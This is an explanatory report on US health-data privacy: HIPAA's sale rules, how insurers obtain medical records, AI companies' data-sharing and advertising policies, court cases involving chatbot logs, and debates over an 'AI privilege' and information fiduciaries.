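Congress ordered the ban in the HITECH Act of 2009. HHS added it to the Privacy Rule in January 2013, and clinics and insurers had until 23 September of that year to comply, according to Inside Privacy's *HITECH Update 11 New Restrictions on Sale of Personal Health Information*.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines a sale as a disclosure for which the organisation "directly or indirectly receives remuneration" from the recipient or someone acting for it. HHS counts non-cash benefits as remuneration, which is why the University of Chicago's licence to use Google's models mattered in the Dinerstein case. If a patient authorises a sale, the authorisation form must state that the organisation will receive payment.

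Money can still change hands in several situations that the rule does not treat as sales.

| Who receives the record | What payment the rule allows |
|---|---|
| A public health authority, such as a disease register | Any |
| Another provider or an insurer, for treatment or payment | Any |
| A company buying the clinic, including during its checks before the purchase | Any |
| A researcher whose project HIPAA permits | The reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data |
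| A contractor working for the clinic | The clinic's fee to the contractor for the work |
| Anyone else to whom HIPAA permits disclosure | The reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data, or a fee that another law allows |

HHS says a sale occurs when an organisation "primarily is being compensated to supply data", as quoted in Holland & Hart's *Use of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes*. A drug company can pay a hospital to run a trial and receive the results, because it is paying for the trial. Because of the word "primarily", it can be unclear whether a contract for both a service and data is a sale. The ban on sales doesn't cover de-identified records, so it doesn't prevent the licensing deals that hospitals make with AI developers.

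### What health insurers may do with claims

When a clinic treats a patient for back pain after a car accident, it sends the diagnosis to the health insurer with the bill, so the insurer doesn't need to buy it. HIPAA treats underwriting as part of the insurer's own operations, so most limits on using the diagnosis this way come from other laws.

Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has required insurers that sell to individuals and small employers to accept applicants regardless of their health. These insurers may vary the premium only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered, and they may not exclude existing conditions. In a large employer's plan, the insurer can charge the whole company more after a year of expensive claims, but the plan may not charge one employee more than similar colleagues because of their health.

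The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums. GINA treats family history as genetic information, so a health insurer may not charge an applicant more because their father had a heart attack at 50.

Some policies fall outside these protections. Short-term health plans can reject people because of their medical history. Companies that sell Medicare supplement insurance can do the same in most states once a person's initial enrolment window has closed. HIPAA lets a health plan refuse to enrol someone who won't sign an authorization for underwriting, as long as the authorization doesn't cover psychotherapy notes.

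Health insurers do buy other kinds of data. *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) cites a 2018 ProPublica investigation which found that insurers used brokers' data to predict people's health costs. One broker inferred that someone who bought plus-size clothing might be at risk of depression. Insurers told ProPublica that they used such predictions to find customers who needed help. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer could not lawfully use a prediction to raise the premium on an individual policy, but it could use one to decide whom to advertise to.

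### How life, disability and long-term-care insurers get records

Life, disability and long-term-care insurers may refuse applicants or charge them more because of their health, and neither the Affordable Care Act nor GINA stops them. They have a serious argument that if a life insurer had to ignore heart disease, people who knew they were ill would buy the most cover, premiums would rise and healthy customers would leave. Health insurance has the same problem, but Congress eased it with premium subsidies and decided that everyone should be able to get care.

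A life insurer may therefore ask about the father's heart attack. A few states restrict how insurers use this kind of information. Since 2020, for example, Florida has barred life, disability and long-term-care insurers from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set premiums for someone who has no diagnosis.

Insurers get medical records mainly through the authorization that comes with the application. The insurer sends it to the applicant's doctors, who may then release the chart. The same paperwork usually lets the insurer consult two kinds of database that few applicants have heard of.

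Prescription-history services, such as Milliman IntelliScript and ExamOne's ScriptCheck, gather records from pharmacies and the companies that manage drug benefits. They can quickly send an insurer several years of prescriptions, with the doses and the prescribing doctors. An underwriter can infer medical conditions from this list. Nitroglycerin tablets, for instance, usually mean a doctor suspected heart disease.

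The other database belongs to MIB, an organisation run for its member life insurers. When someone applies for an individual policy, the insurer may report important medical findings to MIB as short codes. If the person applies to another member within seven years, that insurer can see the codes. This catches people who mention a heart condition to one company and leave it off the next form. MIB's rules do not allow a member to reject someone because of a code alone, so the insurer has to investigate further.

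The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on companies that compile reports about consumers, covers both kinds of database. An insurer that rejects an applicant or charges more because of such a report must tell the applicant and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a copy and dispute mistakes. In 2007 the FTC settled charges that Milliman and a competitor, Ingenix, had sold prescription profiles without telling insurers about these duties.

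Under HIPAA, an applicant can revoke an authorization in writing, except when they signed it to get insurance and another law gives the insurer the right to contest a claim or the policy.

### What "we do not sell" means in an AI company's terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to "sell" personal data, in almost the same words. OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 policy, "We don't 'sell' Personal Data", and repeated the promise for data from connected medical records in its health notice of 19 November. Anthropic states in its September 2026 policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, that it does not "sell" personal data "as that term is defined by applicable laws and regulations".

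The best-known of those laws, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives "sell" a wider meaning than the everyday one. A company sells personal information under the act when it makes the information available to another company for money "or other valuable consideration". In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claim that it had sold customers' data by letting outside companies track them on its website in return for analytics and advertising services. Sephora had told customers that it did not sell their data.

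Under California law, a company *shares* personal information when it passes that information to another company, with or without payment, for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which means choosing ads based on what someone does across different companies' sites and apps. Californians can opt out of both selling and sharing.

An AI company can truthfully say that it does not sell data and still pass it to others, because the definition of a sale leaves out some important transfers. The company may give data to service providers that work on its instructions, or to anyone the user directs it to. It may also hand over its customers' data when another company takes over the business.

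OpenAI's March 2026 policy, which ConductAtlas also recorded, ruled out selling or sharing personal data, as well as "targeted advertising". PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* describes how the 30 April version kept the promise not to sell but dropped the promise not to share. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls this a departure from an earlier promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, though it acknowledges that the new policy does not authorise sales.

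OpenAI says it sends identifiers such as a cookie number, an IP address or a scrambled version of the user's email address to social networks and advertising platforms. It may add whether the person signed up for the free version of ChatGPT or visited a page about a particular product. The partners match the identifiers to their own users and show those users ads for OpenAI's products. OpenAI says it leaves out conversations and uploaded files, so Facebook might learn that the person with back pain uses ChatGPT, but not what they asked it.

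Users can turn this off under "Marketing Privacy" in ChatGPT's data controls. This setting is separate from the one for model training. Anthropic also lets users opt out of sharing for ads that promote its own products, according to the May 2026 wording in ConductAtlas.

OpenAI also allows itself to share aggregated or de-identified data with outside companies, for example to improve its services.

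### Ads inside ChatGPT

OpenAI sells advertisers space next to conversations but does not share the conversations with them. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company picks an ad by matching available ads to the topic of the current chat, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. The advertiser receives totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

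OpenAI also said that during the test, ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health and mental health. It did not say in the same announcement that it would ignore earlier health conversations when choosing ads for other chats, such as one about recipes. It separately rules out using synced medical records to target ads. By August 2026, it had moved from testing ads to launching them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom.

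Advertisers can learn something about a user even if OpenAI tells them nothing. Suppose a shop's ad for baby clothes appears only in chats about baby names. Anyone who clicks it is probably expecting a child or close to someone who is. The shop can record the visit and may have the visitor's name and address from an order. OpenAI says it will build "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

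### What happens to the data when a company is sold

OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose personal data to possible buyers and their advisers while they examine the company, and to transfer the data to the new owner. This also applies in bankruptcy. Under Anthropic's April 2026 policy, in ConductAtlas, the company likewise "will disclose your personal data" in a merger or bankruptcy. These clauses are standard, and a buyer could hardly run a chatbot service without its users' accounts.

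23andMe's bankruptcy tested a clause of this kind. The company sold DNA tests to consumers, so HIPAA did not cover it, and its privacy policy allowed it to transfer customers' data in a bankruptcy. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data on about 15 million people, and offered its business for sale. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, outbid it with $305 million.

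Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal data, the court must appoint an independent privacy ombudsman before approving a sale that violates the policy. When 23andMe went bankrupt, its policy had no such prohibition, but the court appointed an ombudsman anyway, and he urged the company to get customers' express consent. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to require that consent, arguing that a company cannot auction people's rights in their genetic data. The judge approved the sale in June 2025 without requiring consent.

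23andMe moved the data to a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary to Wojcicki's nonprofit, so that it could argue that the data had never gone to an outsider. The nonprofit promised to follow the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests. By then, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data.

Customers were fairly lucky in their buyer, but they had no vote in the negotiation that produced its promises, and each customer's main protection was to delete their data before the sale. Character.AI's users were in a worse position in 2026, because the buyer in the planned auction would have made no such promises.

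A user who wants to keep health chats out of a future sale can also delete them. Deletion will work best if done early, since a company in financial trouble may be slow to answer requests.

### Health apps that passed data to advertisers

The worst-documented leaks of consumer health data went to advertising companies. The FTC brought cases against five companies between 2021 and 2024.

| Company | What it passed on | To whom | Outcome |
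|---|---|---|---|
| Flo, a period and pregnancy tracker | Signals from the app that revealed, for example, that a user was pregnant | Facebook, Google, AppsFlyer and Flurry | A 2021 FTC order with no fine, then a class action |
| GoodRx, a prescription-discount service | Medicines and health conditions, with contact details or device identifiers | Facebook, Google, Criteo and others | 2023: a $1.5 million penalty and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
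| BetterHelp, an online therapy service | Email and IP addresses, and answers to its intake questionnaire | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | 2023: $7.8 million in refunds and a similar ban |
| Premom, an ovulation tracker | Fertility data to the first two recipients; location and device identifiers to the others | Google and AppsFlyer; two Chinese analytics companies | 2023: $200,000 to the FTC, two states and the District of Columbia, and a similar ban |
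| Cerebral, an online mental health clinic | Personal details of nearly 3.2 million people, in many cases including medical information | LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok | 2024: more than $7 million in refunds and penalties, and a ban on using health data for most advertising |

These companies mostly shared data by building other companies' tracking code into their apps and websites to measure their advertising, rather than by selling files for cash. When a Flo user entered that she was pregnant, the app sent Facebook a signal with a name such as "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN" and an identifier for her phone. Facebook could often link the identifier to a profile.

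GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including ones for heart disease and blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook to show them ads. BetterHelp used its customers' email addresses to find similar people who might want therapy.

The companies had all given users assurances about privacy, which made most of the cases possible. The sums were small for the people affected, with BetterHelp refunding about 800,000 customers less than $10 each. The limits on future data sharing probably matter more than the money.

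Flo's users got more from a private lawsuit. Flo agreed to pay $8 million, Google $48 million and Flurry $3.5 million. Meta, Facebook's owner, went to trial, and in August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that it had violated a California law against eavesdropping. Because so many users were affected, Meta's damages could in theory run to billions of dollars. Patients suing over AI scribes are relying on the same law.

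HIPAA did not prevent similar leaks from organisations it covers. Cerebral told HHS that its own disclosures were a breach of patient data. Geoghegan and Winters also report that Blue Shield of California, a health insurer, sent the information of 4.7 million people to Google's advertising service. They add that researchers had found Meta's tracking code on the websites of a third of top US hospitals. HHS told hospitals in 2022 that HIPAA could apply to such trackers even on public pages that required no login, but a federal judge in Texas struck down that part of the guidance in 2024.

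### Has anyone sold chatbot conversations to an insurer?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI company or data broker selling a person's chatbot conversations to an insurer. This is only moderately reassuring, because such deals would be confidential. But an insurer that used a purchased report to reject someone would normally have to tell the applicant, so the practice would be hard to hide for long if it were common.

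However, outsiders have captured and sold chats. Koi, which sells protection against malicious software, found that a free browser add-on called Urban VPN Proxy had been copying conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An update in July 2025 switched this on by default for existing users. The add-on intercepted messages inside the browser even when the user had turned off its main function, which was to hide their location. It and seven related add-ons together had more than eight million users.

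The add-on's publisher is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. Its privacy policy disclosed that it collected AI prompts and passed them on "for marketing analytics purposes", but almost nobody would find that disclosure. Koi names no insurer among the recipients. The AI companies' promises did not protect these users, because the copying took place on the users' computers.

SC Media, a security news site, describes research by Lee Dryburgh, who found captured chatbot conversations in a searchable database that companies pay to use. He ran 205 searches through a marketing platform and retrieved about 490 prompts from at least 435 people. The database replaced account names with codes but kept the full text, which sometimes included names, birth dates and medical details. Dryburgh also found that health workers had pasted in real patients' data. An insurer with access to such a database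 could identify some of the people in it, though nothing in the report suggests that one has tried.

Data also flows from brokers to AI developers. About 30 data brokers on California's 2026 register reported selling data to makers of generative AI, the Stanford researcher Jennifer King told Healthcare Brew (2026).

The Fair Credit Reporting Act would make it risky for a broker to sell chats for underwriting. A company that supplies reports for insurance decisions may not include medical information without the consumer's consent, and the act's definition of medical information includes information that comes from the consumer. A statement such as "My back has hurt since the car accident" would seem to qualify. But the act generally does not count a company's report of its own dealings with a customer as a consumer report, so it might not cover an AI company that sold its own users' chats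 directly to an insurer. In most states, the main obstacle to such a sale would then be the company's promise not to sell.

Insurers have shown interest in ChatGPT as a place to find customers, and *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) describes companies on both sides of the Atlantic that are trying it. *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the British insurer launched an app inside ChatGPT in spring 2026 and extended it to life insurance about two months later. People who use such an app may give health details to an insurer in the same window where they normally talk to a chatbot. Under OpenAI's policy, outside partners' own terms cover the information users share with them. The user requests this sharing and it is not a sale, but it is probably the easiest way for something typed into ChatGPT to reach an insurer.

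### Example: chest pain and a life insurance application

Suppose a 45-year-old in Ohio types "My chest hurts when I climb the stairs" into a personal ChatGPT account. The chatbot advises seeing a doctor promptly, but the person doesn't go. A month later, they apply for $500,000 of life insurance and sign the usual authorization.

| Where the insurer looks | What it finds about the chest pain |
|---|---|
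| The application form and any telephone interview | Whatever the applicant answers |
| A medical examination, if the insurer requires one | Possibly an abnormal heart tracing or high blood pressure, but no record of the symptom |
| The doctor's chart | Nothing, because the applicant did not tell the doctor |
| A prescription-history service | Nothing, because no one prescribed anything |
| MIB | Nothing, unless the applicant disclosed it on an earlier application |
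| OpenAI | Nothing. OpenAI promises not to sell the chat, and the insurer has no power to demand it. |
| A data broker | Almost certainly nothing, unless an add-on copied the chat and the insurer bought it |

Some insurers' authorizations cover any organisation or person with knowledge of the applicant's health, which, read literally, could include OpenAI. But an authorization permits disclosure and does not require it, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to respond. An insurer could in theory ask applicants to export their own chat histories and refuse to insure anyone who declined. Most states have no law specifically against this, but no insurer is known to do it.

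What an applicant must disclose depends on the insurer's questions, whether or not they ever mentioned the symptom to a chatbot. An applicant who has had chest pain but never saw a professional about it can truthfully answer no to "Have you consulted a medical professional about chest pain in the past ten years?" If the form asks "Have you had chest pain?", the truthful answer is yes, even if they have told nobody. In most states, applicants don't have to volunteer information the insurer doesn't ask for, although deliberately hiding something they know to be serious can count as fraud. Many forms also require applicants to report any change in their health before the policy starts.

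A false answer can cost the family the payout. For the first two years of a policy, an insurer can usually cancel it over a misstatement if the truth would have changed its decision or its price. If the policyholder dies of a heart attack after 14 months, the insurer will investigate before it pays. The dated chat could then matter a good deal, because it shows that the applicant knew about the pain. The insurer might get the chat from the family or, if the claim ends in a lawsuit, ask a court to order its disclosure.

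Suppose instead that the person takes the chatbot's advice and sees a doctor. The clinic sends the health insurer a claim with the code for unspecified chest pain, R07.9. The health insurer is not allowed to raise the premium on an individual policy because of that claim. The life insurer will find the visit in the chart and may postpone its decision until the test results arrive. Normal results may well help the application.

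The current rules therefore give someone about to apply for life insurance a reason to describe a symptom to a chatbot instead of a doctor. This is dangerous if the symptom is chest pain, and it gains the applicant little, since they would still have to reveal the symptom to answer honestly if the insurer asked about it directly. Applicants worried about what insurers already know can get a free copy of their MIB file and their prescription-history report once a year and correct any mistakes before they apply.

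## Does an AI service owe the confidentiality that a doctor owes?

Under current US law, an AI service does not owe users the confidentiality that a doctor owes patients. A doctor's obligations are older than HIPAA. They come from professional ethics, a duty that courts enforce when patients sue, and rules of evidence that can keep a medical conversation out of a trial. A company does not take on these duties just because someone tells its chatbot about an illness. It owes users what its terms promise and what consumer and privacy laws require.

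### What binds a doctor besides HIPAA

The Hippocratic oath required doctors to keep patients' secrets more than two thousand years before HIPAA. The American Medical Association's code of ethics still requires them to protect what patients tell them, within the limits of the law, and state licensing boards can discipline those who don't. The duty belongs to the doctor personally, so it applies to a cash-only doctor whom HIPAA does not cover and continues when a doctor changes jobs.

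In many states, patients can also sue for breach of confidence. In *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999), an Ohio hospital gave patients' registration forms to its law firm without asking the patients. The firm looked through them for people who might qualify for federal benefits, which could have helped the hospital get paid. Ohio's Supreme Court held that patients could sue over the disclosure itself. Connecticut's highest court recognised a similar claim in 2018, after a clinic answered a subpoena in a paternity case by mailing a woman's whole file to the court without telling her.

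Doctor-patient privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a patient stop a doctor from revealing in court what the patient said to get treatment. New York passed the first such law in 1828, and most states now have one. Federal courts recognise no general doctor-patient privilege, but they do protect psychotherapy. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), a police officer had seen a social worker for counselling after shooting a man dead, and his family wanted the notes for their lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused to make her hand them over because therapy depends on patients' trust that it will stay private. A patient's statement to a family doctor, such as "My back has hurt since the car accident", could therefore be privileged in a state court but not in a federal criminal trial.

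### How medical confidentiality gives way

Doctor-patient privilege has large exceptions. A patient who sues another driver over a back injury makes the injury an issue in the case, so the driver's lawyers can usually get the relevant records. In California, the privilege does not apply in criminal cases.

The law sometimes requires doctors to disclose confidential information. Every state makes doctors report suspected child abuse, and most make them report gunshot wounds. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned a patient who told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states have since adopted some version of this duty.

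HIPAA lets a clinic obey a court order, but only for the records the order covers. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a judge's order, the clinic first needs assurance that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or has sought a court order protecting the records. Police can get records with a warrant or a grand jury subpoena. They can also use an administrative subpoena, which no judge has to approve, if the request is relevant, specific and limited. To help police find a suspect or a missing person, a hospital may give them a short list of facts such as name, blood type and type of injury, but not DNA.

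These permissions are loose in practice. In 2023, Senator Ron Wyden and two members of the House asked eight large pharmacy companies how they handled police requests for prescription records. None required a warrant unless state law did. Patients can at least learn of such disclosures afterwards by requesting a list under HIPAA, which covers those to courts and police, though an agency can have its own entry withheld for a time.

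### Chat logs in court

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a *Washington Post* investigation, found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The number of cases involving chats is probably higher, since police and litigants do not present everything they collect. In criminal cases the logs often come from the suspect's own phone. A defence lawyer told the reporters that most people agree when police ask to search their phones.

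A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, blaming them for addiction and psychological harm, and the companies' lawyers put his private ChatGPT conversations into the public record. A therapist's notes might not have stayed private either, because he had made his mental health the subject of the lawsuit. But a therapist would normally have explained the limits of confidentiality at the first session.

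The largest demand for chats came from a copyright case unrelated to the users. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted logs showing what ChatGPT produces. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those a privacy law required it to delete.

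District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That seems a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats, since people also delete conversations about their health. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved.

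The publishers also wanted to read conversations. The *Times* originally sought 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI later argued that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant and proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million in anonymised form, under a protective order that restricts who may see them (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). Stein affirmed Wang's ruling in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). If health is as common in those logs as in the chats that Rutgers University analysed, about two million of them are mainly about health.

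Hospitals also receive demands for the records of patients who are not part of the lawsuit, and privilege can block those demands. Courts in Illinois and Ohio have refused to make health providers produce such records, even with the names removed. Courts in some other states allow disclosure in that form.

### The Heppner ruling

After learning that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges from his home. He argued that the documents were privileged because he had used information from his lawyers and had prepared the documents to discuss with them.

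In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were privileged. The judge wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their chats, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, which says that it cannot give formal legal advice. The judge left open whether the result might differ if they had told him to.

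The judge seems to have overstated his point about training, because the policy he cited dates from February 2025, before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default. His point is much stronger for later chats.

The reasoning against attorney-client privilege for chatbot conversations would probably also defeat a claim of medical privilege, because the chatbot is not a doctor, the company may read and reuse the conversation, and consumer services generally tell users not to rely on them for medical advice.

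Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that the judge applied the wrong test. Courts already protect some conversations with interpreters, accountants and other non-lawyers when these are necessary for the lawyer's work, even if the client chose the helper. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots. They do not think a company's training on prompts should automatically destroy the privilege, because the client need only take reasonable steps to keep a conversation confidential. On their reasoning, a patient who used a chatbot to organise their symptoms before an appointment might be able to claim privilege in a state with a broad medical privilege, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

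In two 2026 rulings, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts protected the AI chats of people who were representing themselves. The rule in those cases covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, so it would not help a person who was only asking about back pain.

### Can someone get a chat from the company?

In the newest ruling, on 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations of the 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The judge noted that the shooter had presented herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, and treated its replies to her as a central issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge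 shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

That last finding could affect many other users. The act generally stops email providers from giving a private litigant the contents of messages in response to a subpoena. If it covered chatbots, a litigant would find it harder to get a chat from OpenAI than a chart from a clinic. Otherwise, users depend more on the company's own rules. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on civil requests that it will notify users before disclosing data "where legally possible and appropriate", and that it may object if the other side has not first tried to get the chats from the user.

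The table compares the two sides for the sentence about the back.

| Who wants it | From the clinic's chart | From the chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The other driver, whom the patient is suing over the injury | Usually available, because the patient has made the injury an issue | Available if relevant |
| An opponent in an unrelated lawsuit | Often privileged in state court | Not privileged. A judge can still limit or refuse the request. |
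| Police investigating a crime | A warrant or subpoena, sometimes without a judge's approval | Usually a search warrant for the text. A subpoena can be enough for account details. |
| Someone the person threatens | The doctor may warn them, and in many states must take steps to protect them | OpenAI reports threats to police under its own policy. Whether it has a legal duty is unsettled. |

Courts may give AI companies a therapist's duty to warn of threats without a therapist's other duties. OpenAI says that its reviewers report users to police when they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account in June 2025 but did not alert police, and the victims' families now accuse it of negligence. If they win, AI companies will have a stronger reason to read and report conversations, but users will still have no legal privilege.

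### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government demands for user data.

| Company and period | Demands for the content of chats | Demands for other data, such as names and email addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 |

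In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content demands it received, covering 84 accounts. A year earlier, it had disclosed data from 17 accounts in response to such demands. Anthropic complied with both of its content demands but provided data in response to only seven of the other 20 demands. Anthropic says it notifies the users concerned unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

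These numbers are small next to the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but they are growing quickly. Demands to OpenAI for content nearly doubled in six months. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. The counts leave out chats that police find on a suspect's phone and those that an opponent gets in a civil lawsuit. OpenAI declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how often it reports users to police on its own initiative. Hospitals have no general duty to publish such figures, so nobody can say whether they or chatbot companies receive more demands per person.

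### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that the law should change to protect conversations with AI. He first raised the idea of "some version of AI privilege" while promoting Thrive AI Health, a health-coaching venture, according to Business Insider. In June 2025, during the dispute over deleted chats, he wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". According to Quartz, he later said that many young people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and called it "very screwed up" that OpenAI could have to produce those conversations in a lawsuit.

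The argument for a legal privilege covering AI chats has some force. *Jaffee* protects therapy because people will not speak honestly if a court might hear what they say, and that is also true of someone who can't afford a therapist and types the same words into a chatbot. But Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, replies that courts protect particular relationships, not every conversation that serves the same function. In his account, recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, communication for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He finds that AI chats meet none of these conditions. A therapist can lose a licence for revealing what a patient said, whereas a company can rewrite its own terms. Diaries can be just as intimate as AI chats, and they are not privileged.

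Robbins also warns that a privilege would protect the companies. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI wanted to keep the chats sealed, while the families' lawyers wanted most of them public because the replies are evidence of what the product did. Robbins would prefer laws that limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and how they use them, and that let judges order disclosure in serious cases. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, told Quartz he could imagine a privilege where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, but not for every conversation.

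An AI privilege would keep chats out of court, but it would not by itself stop a company from using them to improve its product. If a user sued over a car accident, OpenAI could refuse to show the other driver's lawyers what the user had said about their back and still train a model on it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* identifies this as the proposal's largest problem, because it is hard to justify hiding chats from judges while the company studies them for training or advertising. A credible version might have to forbid companies from accessing protected chats, or make access technically impossible, in which case they also could not train on the chats or hand them to the police.

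OpenAI's position in court is less protective than Altman's. In August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms saying her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties" (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). Patients do not give up medical confidentiality as easily by signing a clinic's forms.

### Information fiduciaries

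A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest because that person depends on them, as patients depend on doctors. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar position because they invite people to trust them with sensitive information, and users cannot see what happens to it. He proposed that the law impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on these companies, though narrower ones than a doctor's. Companies could still make money from personal data, including through advertising, but could not use it to manipulate or betray the people who supplied it.

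This theory gives companies more freedom to improve their products than its name suggests. It would probably be acceptable for a company to train on the sentence about the back if users could reasonably expect this and it did not hurt them, but not to sell the sentence to a life insurer.

Doctors owe their patients a stricter form of loyalty. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor treating John Moore for leukaemia had used cells from his body to create a patented cell line. California's Supreme Court held that Moore did not own the cells, but that a doctor must disclose a research or financial interest before getting a patient's consent to treatment. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a company could use a conversation only if it had told the person plainly, before they typed anything, what it stood to gain, and a privacy policy that few people open would hardly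 be enough.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen rejected the analogy with doctors in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business that makes its money from users' data and attention cannot also put users first. A doctor is normally paid to treat the patient. They also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make the companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from firmer measures, such as breaking up the companies or banning certain practices.

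Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while serving shareholders, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems right, but the duty's vagueness is a problem, because the company would be the first to judge whether training was loyal. Khan and Pozen had advertising-funded companies such as Facebook in mind. Someone who pays for a chatbot is more like a patient than someone who uses a free one with advertisements, yet OpenAI trains on data from both by default. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but users cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong.

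### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means information moving in line with the norms of the setting where someone gave it. She later specified that a full description of a movement covers who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. A change in any one of these can break the norms. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about their back problem, but would object if the doctor told their boss.

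Judged this way, using chats for product improvement looks doubtful when the user is asking for medical help. The person and the symptom are the same as in a clinic, but the information now also goes to the people and systems that build a commercial model. The terms also change, because a patient tells a doctor in confidence, to get help, whereas the company may use the chat unless the user turns off a setting. Nissenbaum treats such a break as a presumption against the practice, which the company could overcome by showing that it serves the purposes of health care better than the old norms do. It would help the company's case if later patients got better answers, and weaken it if people hid symptoms for fear of exposure. Asking permission first would keep much of the benefit with less of the harm, so the theory favours an opt-in for health chats.

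The comparison with doctors is weakest in its choice of setting, because OpenAI could say that a general chatbot is more like a search engine, which few people expect to behave like a doctor. Norms for chatbots are also still forming, partly through the companies' default settings. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argued that online activities should generally follow the norms of the activities they extend, as online banking follows those of banking. On that view, the medical comparison is strongest where a company invites people to connect their medical records and ask about them, as OpenAI does with Health.

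### Hospitals have commercial interests too

An AI company could defend itself by pointing to hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering and the University of Chicago's hospital both made deals with technology companies over patients' data without asking the patients. If a hospital can profit from information patients give to get help, it seems unfair to hold a chatbot company to a higher standard.

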